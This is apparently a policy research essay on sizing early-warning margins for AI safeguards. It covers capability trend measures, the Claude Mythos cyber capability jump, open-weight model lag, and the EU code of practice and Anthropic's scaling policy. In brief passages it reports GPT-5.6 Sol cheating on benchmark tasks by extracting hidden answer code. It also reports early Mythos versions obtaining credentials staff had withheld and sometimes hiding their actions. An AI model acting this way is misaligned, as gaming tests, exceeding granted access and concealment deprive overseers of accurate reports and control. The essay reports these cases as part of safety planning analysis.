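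METR's first analysis, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since 2023. As of October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, gives a doubling time of about 129 days (about 4.2 months) for that period, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

This test can no longer reliably measure the leading models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and according to the news site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026.

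OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem because it often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. METR (2026) put its horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if the testers discard those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or 19 months of growth at the current pace. The choice of scoring rule can therefore shift the estimate by almost the whole lead time of ASL-3. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

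The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the ceiling of any single test by combining many of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, then choose the values that best reproduce the known scores with this formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

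Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two benchmarks, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can be placed on the same scale even if they share no tests. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores for each model. It fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

Epoch AI found that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. According to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, the leading score rose from 122 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 in November 2026. If it had risen by 14 points a year from the 136.6 that OpenAI's o1-mini scored in September 2024, it would have reached about 167, so the record is half a year ahead of the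 trend.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, applies the time-horizon method to hacking. It uses a stricter success rate of 80% and limits how much text a model can process in each attempt. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate in November 2025 was eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above the 4.7-month trend, so the doubling time may already be shorter.

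### Converting months into ability

If a measure doubles every d months, a lead time of L months spans L/d doublings, so the margin is a factor of 2^(L/d). With a doubling time of 4 months, 24 months of work spans six doublings, which gives a margin of a factor of 64. The Epoch index rises linearly at 14 points a year, so its margin is L × 14/12 points.

| Lead time | METR time horizon, doubling every 129 days | Epoch index, 14 points a year | AISI cyber horizon, doubling every 4.7 months |
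|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.7x | 7 points | 2.4x |
| 20 months | 26x | 23 points | 19x |
| 36 months | 360x | 42 points | 200x |

These figures cover only the lead time. Adding a three-month test interval and a month to decide would raise the margin on the Epoch index by about 5 points and nearly double the other two margins.

For example, suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete a task that takes a person a month, or about 167 working hours. A warning six months ahead would come at a horizon of about 62 hours, a warning 20 months ahead at about 6 hours, and a warning 36 months ahead at 28 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had already passed the 36-month warning level, with a horizon of an hour.

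Small changes in the doubling time change the margin far more for long lead times than for short ones. Across METR's confidence interval for the doubling time, the margin for 6 months runs from 2.2x to 3.4x, and the margin for 36 months from about 120x to about 1,500x. Revising the test can also change the margin. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the measured doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Although no model had changed, that would have raised the margin for 20 months from 13x to 25x.

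The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human timings. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with allowances for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A margin is the ratio of two horizons, so an error that inflates both by the same factor cancels out. The error would still matter if the developer defined the capability threshold by real work, such as a month-long break-in, and the warning level by METR's tasks.

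### Where the warning for ASL-3 had to be

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections took 20 months, from the first outline in September 2023 to May 2025. A warning would have had to trigger on the models of September 2023 to start that work in time.

The leading model then was GPT-4, with an Epoch score of 122 and a time horizon of 3.5 minutes by METR's revised estimate. In May 2025, the new Claude Opus 4 had a horizon of 101 minutes, and OpenAI's o3 had the highest Epoch score, 147, which it had set the month before. The warning level therefore had to lie 25 points below the leading score of May 2025, or a factor of 29 below Claude Opus 4's horizon. At current rates, the margins for 20 months would be similar, at 23 points and a factor of 26, but METR and Epoch fitted their trends partly to these same models.

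GPT-4 had a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a person three and a half minutes. A weapons test easy enough for GPT-4 to set off the alarm would have revealed almost nothing about weapons capability. Anthropic's model at the time, Claude 2, was probably weaker than GPT-4.

A developer in 2023 also could not have known that progress would speed up. Suppose it had correctly guessed that danger would begin at 147 and assumed growth of 6 points a year, roughly the pace before reasoning models. It would have allowed a margin of 10 points for 20 months of work, so it would have set the warning level at 137. o1-mini came within half a point of that level in September 2024, and o1 clearly passed it in December with 142.7. Even if the developer had counted o1-mini as reaching the warning level, 20 months of work would have ended in May 2026, a year late.

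AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, trailed the leading closed models in hacking by four to seven months. If the lag were the same in biology, filters that arrived a year late would restrict an ability that people could already get from an open-weight model without any filter.

Anthropic avoided this delay because it started work on the strength of a forecast instead of waiting for a test.

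The factor of 29 may also overstate how much models improved. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Of the 4.9 doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4, 3.1 took place below 30 minutes and so represent relatively little progress. But growth did not slow once the horizon passed 30 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling about every three months since Claude Opus 4. A developer that sizes its margin by the average since 2023 is therefore mixing doublings that required little improvement with doublings that required more, and the second kind have lately come faster.

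### Where the warning for SL5 has to be

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. If the whole job takes 36 months, as the earlier example assumed, a company that wants SL5 working by the end of 2028 should have started at the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of a little over five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled that within three months.

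The result is similar on the Epoch index. At 14 points a year, the leading score would rise from the current record of 174 to about 204 by the end of 2028. Subtracting 42 points for the lead time puts the warning level at 162, well below the record. For the end of 2029, the projected score is 218 and the warning level is 176, just above the record. Adding a three-month test interval and a month to decide lowers the 2029 warning level to 171, which a released model has already passed.

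These projections assume that the pace holds, and nobody knows what a model with a score of 204 could do. The start dates depend on fewer assumptions. A 36-month job due by the end of 2029 must start by the end of 2026, however fast models improve. Even a company that wants only the 30 months of slow work done by the end of 2028, leaving six months of activation for later, should have started by mid-2026.

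### An alarm that never stops

With the record at 174, a margin of 42 points would already have triggered a warning for every danger that begins at 216 or below. The warning would be the same for a danger three months away as for one three years away, and people tend to stop noticing a warning that is always on.

Such an early alarm also gives little indication of when the danger will arrive. At 14 points a year, a model needs 36 months to cover 42 points. At 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning, it would need seven years. At 29 points a year, a recent rate on Anthropic's own version of the index, it would need only 17 months. A 7-point margin would last between 3 and 14 months across the same rates, so the timing of a later alarm can be wrong by months rather than years.

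False alarms cost money too. A company that starts building a shielded data centre three years ahead may find that the danger takes longer to arrive or needs a different defence. Its chips and equipment may also be out of date by the time it needs them. The same money could have paid for better basic security, which companies at or below SL3 still lack.

All of this is true, but it doesn't shorten the lead time. If a safeguard takes 36 months to build and the danger may be 36 months away, work on the safeguard has to start now. A permanent breach means that a company should start the slow work, which it needs to do only once. It can then set a later, narrower warning for the remaining steps.

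This suggests using two warnings. The company would order long-lead items after a start-work warning, which can be based on a general index because it needs only a rough date. It would switch the safeguard on after an activation warning, which should be based on tests of the specific danger. If activation takes six months, testing comes every three months and a decision takes one month, the activation margin has to cover ten months. That is about 12 points on the Epoch index, or roughly a fivefold increase in METR's time horizon.

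The company can also limit the cost of a false start by doing the cheap preparation first and committing to a building only if the forecasts still hold. A false alarm about one danger is also less wasteful when the safeguard protects against several. For example, securing the model's weights is useful whether the model turns out to be dangerous in biology, hacking or AI research. Filters against biological misuse protect only against that danger, but they take less time to build, so the company can wait for better evidence before starting on them.

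The reply is weaker on priorities, because if the start-work warning has gone off for every danger, a company cannot use it to decide which safeguard to build first or how much to spend. A company could also claim to have started work with only two employees and a planning document, so the warning needs milestones, such as a date for choosing a site or for agreeing a chip design with the manufacturer. For a safeguard that takes six months in total, one warning without milestones is enough.

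### Whether a general index tracks any one danger

General measures can disagree even with each other. Epoch AI compared four and found that progress sped up on three of them, but not the fourth, when reasoning models arrived. METR found similar exponential trends in time horizons in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Its own tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a long time horizon on them is only indirect evidence of ability in biology.

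Hacking ability shows how a specific skill can improve faster than the overall trend. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in 2025 that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The jumps of April 2026 were among the largest AISI had seen. A developer that relied on the Epoch trend alone would have planned for the usual 14 points a year and had no warning of the sharp rise in hacking ability.

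An index can also overstate what models do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. For September 2026, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The gap had widened since June because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation.

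Naam takes this as evidence that the popular forecasts are badly wrong. The implications for warning margins depend on the danger. Research inside a company is messy, and METR has found that models do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. A capability threshold for automated research may therefore be further off than the index suggests, and a margin set by the index would then be wider than necessary. Breaking into a computer is closer to a benchmark task, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't, so a margin set the same way could be too narrow.

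These problems matter more for the activation warning than for the start-work warning. An error of several months is tolerable when a company is deciding whether to begin a three-year project, but it could use up most of a ten-month activation margin.

### When the pace changes

A margin fixed in points or doublings provides the intended lead time only if growth continues at the rate used to set it. OpenAI's loss data are the most dramatic sign that this rate can change. Cotra and Denain calculated that loss on OpenAI's own code fell about seven times faster after February 2026 than before. If a developer had sized a margin in loss for 20 months of work at the old rate of 0.022 a year, the margin would have been 0.037, and a model would cross it in less than three months at the new rate. A margin sized for 36 months would last about five months.

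Before 2026, the same measure would have failed in the opposite way. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. On METR's revised scale, the time horizon had already grown about 60-fold by GPT-5. A warning level set in loss could have failed to trigger during all of that progress, because most of it came from reasoning and other training after the first stage.

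It is uncertain how much of the 2026 acceleration reflects real ability. During this period, OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens, which may affect comparisons with the oldest models. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. If gw is right about the backlog of delayed research, the speed-up may also be temporary.

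The Epoch index and METR's own index show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a possible explanation that METR researchers proposed on 5 December. They suggest that models differ in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning, and that loss would not capture this difference. If they are right, the sevenfold change overstates the change in what models can do.

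Separate evidence points to a smaller acceleration at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding was that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase.

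dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, cites a trend of 29 points a year on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, but argues that a different reading fits the data quite well. In that reading, scores jumped once when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and have since risen 1.63 times as fast as before. If the old rate was about half of 29, the continuing pace would be about 24 points a year.

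The doubling at Anthropic seems to conflict with a steady rise of 14 points a year in the leading score. In November 2026, nostalgebraist suggested an explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. Progress in OpenAI's models became about twice as fast in 2024 and set the pace for the industry. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and it spent the following months catching up. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale training of reasoning models, and that AI research assistants had less to do with it. Whatever the cause, Anthropic now leads, so the leading score may start to rise at Anthropic's pace. The record of 174, half a year ahead of the trend, fits the start of such a change, although a single score is weak evidence.

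Suppose a developer places a capability threshold at 200 and needs 20 months to build its safeguards. At 14 points a year, the warning level is about 177, slightly above the current record, so the developer thinks it has time. If the rate is actually 29 points a year, and the two versions of the index are comparable, the warning level should have been about 152. The developer then has less than 11 months left and is already nine months late because it underestimated the rate.

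Margins are therefore better set in months. After each round of tests, the developer can multiply those months by the latest growth rate and adjust the warning level to match. Kaplan considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, so a sudden fall in loss could be a good reason to recalculate early, even if loss is a poor unit for the margin.

Recalculating the margin still requires data, which outsiders get late. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's model losses in November, nine months after the trend broke. A regulator or rival relying on public figures would have used the old growth rate for those nine months.

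A company can protect itself by sizing the margin for the faster rate from the start, but this soon becomes impractical for long lead times. At 29 points a year, 36 months of work needs a margin of 87 points, and the leading score has risen by 52 since GPT-4. No test of a model can provide that much warning, so the work has to start on a forecast alone. The cautious margin is still practical for activation, at 24 points instead of 12. If the pace doubled, a 12-point margin would leave a company less than five months between the warning and the threshold, and activation alone takes six.

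## When capability jumps: Claude Mythos and cyberattack skill in 2026

When capability growth speeds up over several models, a developer can recalculate its margin after each one. A jump is harder to handle because months of progress arrive in a single model. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyberattack skill. Anthropic did not yet have the filters it wanted against misuse for cyberattacks, so it let only selected organisations use the model. It released a similar model to the public nine weeks later, with filters in place, but everyone else, whose software the model could attack, probably needs years to prepare.

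### How big the jump was

An attacker needs to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner has not allowed. The evidence for a jump is much stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares how well Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, exploit web browser flaws that have since been fixed. In earlier work, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably, although the test left out some of the browser's defences and almost every success used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), Anthropic's Cheng, Lucas and colleagues call this skill a "step-change" and give it as one of the main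 reasons for the restricted release.

Outside tests also found a large improvement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16. The network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

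Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploits. It puts Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was two to three months ahead of the trend.

The case for a jump in finding flaws is weaker. Anthropic reported thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million of free use, and a search on that scale with an older model might also have found many. In curl, a heavily audited code library that people had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos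 Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

### What the tests and forecasts had shown

Anthropic seems to have had no formal warning level for cyberattack skill. Its risk assessment under the Responsible Scaling Policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. The system card discusses hacking in a separate chapter, and a footnote states that the policy did not require Anthropic to withhold the model.

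Anthropic tested for hacking skill, but the tests had become too easy. Mythos Preview solved every challenge in one standard set on every attempt and came close to the maximum score on nearly all the other tests. A developer can learn from such results that a model is strong, but not how strong. AISI had a similar problem. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon unless AISI limits the text per attempt.

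Mythos Preview also exceeded forecasts based on AISI's February trend of a doubling every 4.7 months. That estimate had looked solid because leaving out any one model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI does not know whether the model was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. A later version of the same model did better still, finishing the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and completing a second simulated network that no earlier model had completed. A developer that tests only new releases would miss an improvement like this.

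Anthropic's version of the Epoch index showed progress accelerating to between 1.86 and 4.3 times its earlier pace, depending on when the analysts dated the change. The range is wide partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model's capability precisely.

Anthropic saw early signs during training that the model would be very capable in general. It held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour and then made an early version available to staff on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. According to Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026), the company's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, described the model's hacking skill as an unintended result of using reinforcement learning to make it better at writing code. In Washington Technology's *World needs to 'get ready' for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026), co-founder Jack Clark said the company should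 now expect its next really big model to have such abilities from the start.

### Restricting access while the filters were built

Anthropic could immediately apply an improved version of its ASL-3 filters to Mythos Preview to guard against biological misuse. It was monitoring for hacking but not yet blocking it.

It therefore limited who could use the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Probes watched for three kinds of activity:

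- work that is almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms
- work with some legitimate uses but a high potential for harm, such as developing exploits
- work that is usually legitimate, such as looking for flaws

The probes did not block any of it, because the partners needed to do some of the same things to protect their own systems. For a general release, Anthropic planned to always block the first kind and to block the second in many or most cases. It would first test the new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model.

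Access then widened in stages. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes additional partners, most of which are responsible for code where a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. On 9 June, Anthropic opened its first model of this class to the general public, with safeguards against hacking and biological threats, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply for stronger models with fewer blocks.

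Getting from the first internal use to a public release with filters took 15 weeks. This is probably closer to an activation time than to a full lead time, since Anthropic already knew how to build probes and classifiers. A developer that trusted the trend would still have been late, because it would have expected this level of skill in November 2026, seven months after it arrived, and would have started on the filters in late July.

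Restricting access made up for the missing filters reasonably well, but unlike an early-warning margin, it starts only once the dangerous model exists. By 7 April, the weights of Mythos Preview had existed for at least six weeks, and limiting access to a list of partners did nothing to protect them from theft. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* points out that the incentive to steal them had just risen significantly.

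The partner list also did not cover use inside the company. Early versions of the model sometimes took reckless actions on Anthropic's own systems, such as obtaining login credentials that staff had deliberately withheld. In rare cases, these versions tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know how risky they were when it first let staff use them.

### How long everyone else had

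Restricted access also gave outsiders time to repair their software before attackers had an equally capable model. That time runs out once an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, if not sooner, because no developer can monitor or cut off a model that people run on their own computers. Many open-weight models are released with weak safeguards. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

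The lag between open-weight and frontier models on cyber tasks has been shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates it at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months for GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. On tests of single skills, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 from February, which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found. On simulated attacks with many steps, it only matched a model from November 2025. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) put its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

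Open models lag less in general ability than in cyberattack skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, and Raschka (2026) calculated 93 days for the best open model in December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* A defender who relied on the general figure would expect the danger somewhat too early, which is safer than expecting it too late.

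None of these lags directly predicts when open models will catch up with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 was matching models from before the jump, and AISI warns against inferring from its result whether open models will repeat the jump. If open models follow the old trend, they will take 13 to 14 months to catch up, which is the seven months by which Mythos Preview was ahead of that trend plus their usual lag of six to seven months. Epoch AI's interval for the size of the jump widens this range to 9 to 20 months.

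| Basis for the estimate | When open models match Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Usual lag of 6–7 months, counted from April 2026 | October–November 2026 |
| Clinton's guess of 7–10 months, made in June 2026 | January–April 2027 |
| Usual lag plus the seven-month jump | May–June 2027 |
| Clark's guess of 12–18 months, counted from April 2026 | April–October 2027 |

The earliest dates already look wrong for GLM-5.3. Counting back from its August release puts its hacking skill level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Clark's dates may also be too early, since Clark expected other companies to match Mythos Preview in a few months and open models to follow "a year to a year and a half later".

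Clinton's guess makes sense if open models can also jump in capability, and there is some reason to think they can. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributes all of the model's gains to further training of the base model it used for GLM-5.2. If Anthropic's jump came from better coding, another developer could see a similar unexpected jump without first training a larger model.

Defenders need longer than most of these dates allow. Anthropic thinks defending the world's computer infrastructure "might take years", but it expected AI to advance substantially within a few months. AI has mainly sped up finding flaws. Palo Alto Networks, one of the partners, said the latest models did a year's worth of penetration testing (staged attacks on its own systems) in under three weeks. But someone still has to fix each flaw, send out the update and get people to install it.

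Publishing a fix can help attackers for a while because it reveals where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 could turn published browser fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. The model succeeded against six versions of a browser with more than 200 million users, for about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore have to install updates faster even before open models reach Mythos Preview's level.

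The number of flaws is also rising. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a flood of critical disclosures that people called "Black October" and reports of overstretched emergency teams. Lambert expects the rise to take a long time to level off.

Clinton also guessed in June that about 18 very hard months would follow once open models caught up. If they caught up in the middle of the 7–10 month range, that period would end in September 2028, 29 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If defenders need all 29 months, the shortfall is 15 to 16 months with open models catching up in May or June 2027. It would have been 22 to 23 months if they had caught up in October or November 2026.

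To avoid a shortfall, defenders would have had to start that much earlier, between May 2024 and January 2025. In spring 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, so testing them would have persuaded almost no one to start.

These figures depend heavily on one person's guess, and they treat all defenders alike. A large software company with early access may be well protected long before a small firm that rarely updates its software. Clinton also expects defenders to eventually gain a lasting advantage, because software makers will use AI to remove flaws before they sell their products. Even if that is right, people who still depend on old software in 2027 will benefit little.

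### A bigger safety stock or protections that are always ready

One response is to add more safety stock to the margin. In the worked example at the start, where growth was one unit a month, a safety stock of 7.4 units covered 95% of cases. A jump equal to seven months of growth would use up most of that stock, leaving almost nothing for delays in building the safeguards, and a 13-month jump would far exceed it.

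The formula would not have prepared the developer for either. It used a standard deviation of 0.5 units for monthly growth. The seven extra units gained in the two months after Opus 4.6 are about ten standard deviations, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution. The developer would have to add a separate allowance for jumps, and one covering 13 months would raise the total margin from 25.4 units to 38.4.

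This approach has some merit, because the jump was limited in size and Epoch AI could measure it. A developer could collect past departures from the trend and base its allowance on the largest. But the size of one large jump is a poor predictor of the size of the next, and a margin doesn't help with an ability that has no warning level. The next jump could also happen in a field where the tests are already too easy to detect it.

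Alternatively, a company can have protections ready whatever the tests show. Anthropic already had biology filters, for example, and could apply them to Mythos Preview without waiting. If it had brought its hacking filters to the same stage in 2025, it might have avoided most of the 15-week wait. But a company cannot afford to keep a finished defence ready for every danger, so it needs some forecast to choose which dangers to prepare for.

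Outside defenders have strong reason to prepare regardless. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to do so. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads this as an admission that restricting access can no longer keep such abilities from attackers. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that a focus on controlling models may draw money and attention away from repairing weak systems. Control and repair don't have to compete, though, since Project Glasswing combined restricted access with free use of the model for repairs and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

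The better response depends mostly on how long the protection takes to build. Filters that take 15 weeks to build need a margin of about seven and a half months, including a three-month test interval and a month to decide. Adding 13 months for a jump in capability brings the margin to about 20 months, which is wide but manageable if the tests are good enough. Securing model weights and repairing the world's software take years and should already have started, so a larger margin would not change what anyone needs to do now.

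## Planning by date: the European code of practice and Anthropic's 2026 policy

When safeguards take years to build, a developer has to start work based on a forecast of when they will be needed. The developer needs two dates, one for when a model could reach the capability threshold and one for when the safeguards will work. The European Union's code of practice requires an estimate of the first date, and Anthropic's 2026 policy sets public target dates for some of its safeguards. Neither document requires the developer to compare the two dates. Anthropic thinks its models might automate AI research as soon as early 2027, but its main security upgrade is not due until July of that year.

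### What the European code requires

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most advanced models.

A company that signs the chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* promises to define "systemic risk tiers", which work like capability thresholds, and to describe the safeguards it would need at each one. It also promises to estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. The company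 must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

A planner needs to know both when the next tier will arrive and how long its safeguards will take to build, but the code requires an estimate only of the first. A company that expects the next tier in 18 months and needs 20 months to build the safeguards is already two months late. The code also doesn't require dates for later tiers. Suppose a company expects the next tier in a year and the one after that in two and a half years, and the later tier calls for a safeguard that takes three years to build. The company should have started six months ago, but its required estimate would not show this.

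The code does require a safety margin when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, the margin has to allow for uncertainty about:

- the source of the risk, for instance if the model gains abilities after the tests
- the assessment, for instance if the testers did not draw out everything the model can do
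- the safeguards, for instance if someone gets around them or switches them off

The first two are similar to the growth and measurement-error terms in the rule for a warning margin. The third covers safeguards that exist but fail. The list doesn't include the time needed to build safeguards. A careful company could use the first item to account for the abilities a model will gain during that time, but the code doesn't require this.

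Instead, when safeguards are unfinished, the code lets a company continue to develop, sell or use a model only if the company judges the risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the company has to restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again before it proceeds. Like a promise to pause, this would make a small margin safe if the company kept to it strictly. But the company makes the judgement itself, and the code doesn't define "soon", which could mean the next release or the next three years.

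The regular reviews cover too short a period for safeguards that take more than a year to build. A company has to reassess its framework at least every 12 months, taking into account how it expects to develop and use its models over the following 12. Suppose a danger is 13 months away at one review, and the safeguards take 20 months to build. The danger falls outside the 12-month period, so the company does nothing. At the next review, the danger is one month away, and safeguards started then will be 19 months late. The estimate for the next tier has no 12-month limit, so a company that acted on its own forecast could avoid this.

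Companies may also add security in stages as their models become more capable. This works for controls that take weeks to install, but not for those that take much longer, such as shielded buildings. The code partly addresses this problem by requiring companies to consider their models' expected abilities when they choose which attackers to defend against.

### Few public dates

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its framework under the code, defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It gives no date for reaching any of them. OpenAI has applied a kind of margin by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This margin allows for errors in the tests but adds no time to build safeguards.

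OpenAI's full framework may contain dates, but chip makers, builders and security researchers can't plan around them unless OpenAI publishes them. OpenAI would not need a new format to do so, because METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, has a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers.

Someone also has to check the estimates. In a statement published with the chapter in July 2025, the chapter's chairs worried that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of following frontier AI developments, and they asked the Commission to create a foresight unit.

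Anthropic has published one date that others can use. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says its systems could plausibly fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams "as soon as early 2027". That date is the early end of a range, the end that matters most for safety. Anthropic doesn't say how likely its systems are to reach this point that early.

### What happened to the promise to wait

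GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In 2023, Anthropic combined this promise with a 6x warning margin. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, withdrew the general promise.

In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that every leading developer have security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Its own plan for such models is to do ambitious security research, monitor its internal AI development closely, assess its models' behaviour, improve red-teaming and publish risk reports. The plan doesn't specify a security level.

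Anthropic's main stated reason is a collective action problem, since the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one company pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

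The other reason is that Anthropic may be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's announcement, cites RAND's view that robust protection against states will need government help. But RAND wrote that about SL5, and Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for the industry. RAND's view is a good reason not to promise SL5, but it doesn't show that a single company can't reach SL4.

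Two narrower promises to delay survive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, applies them only to models that pass its threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
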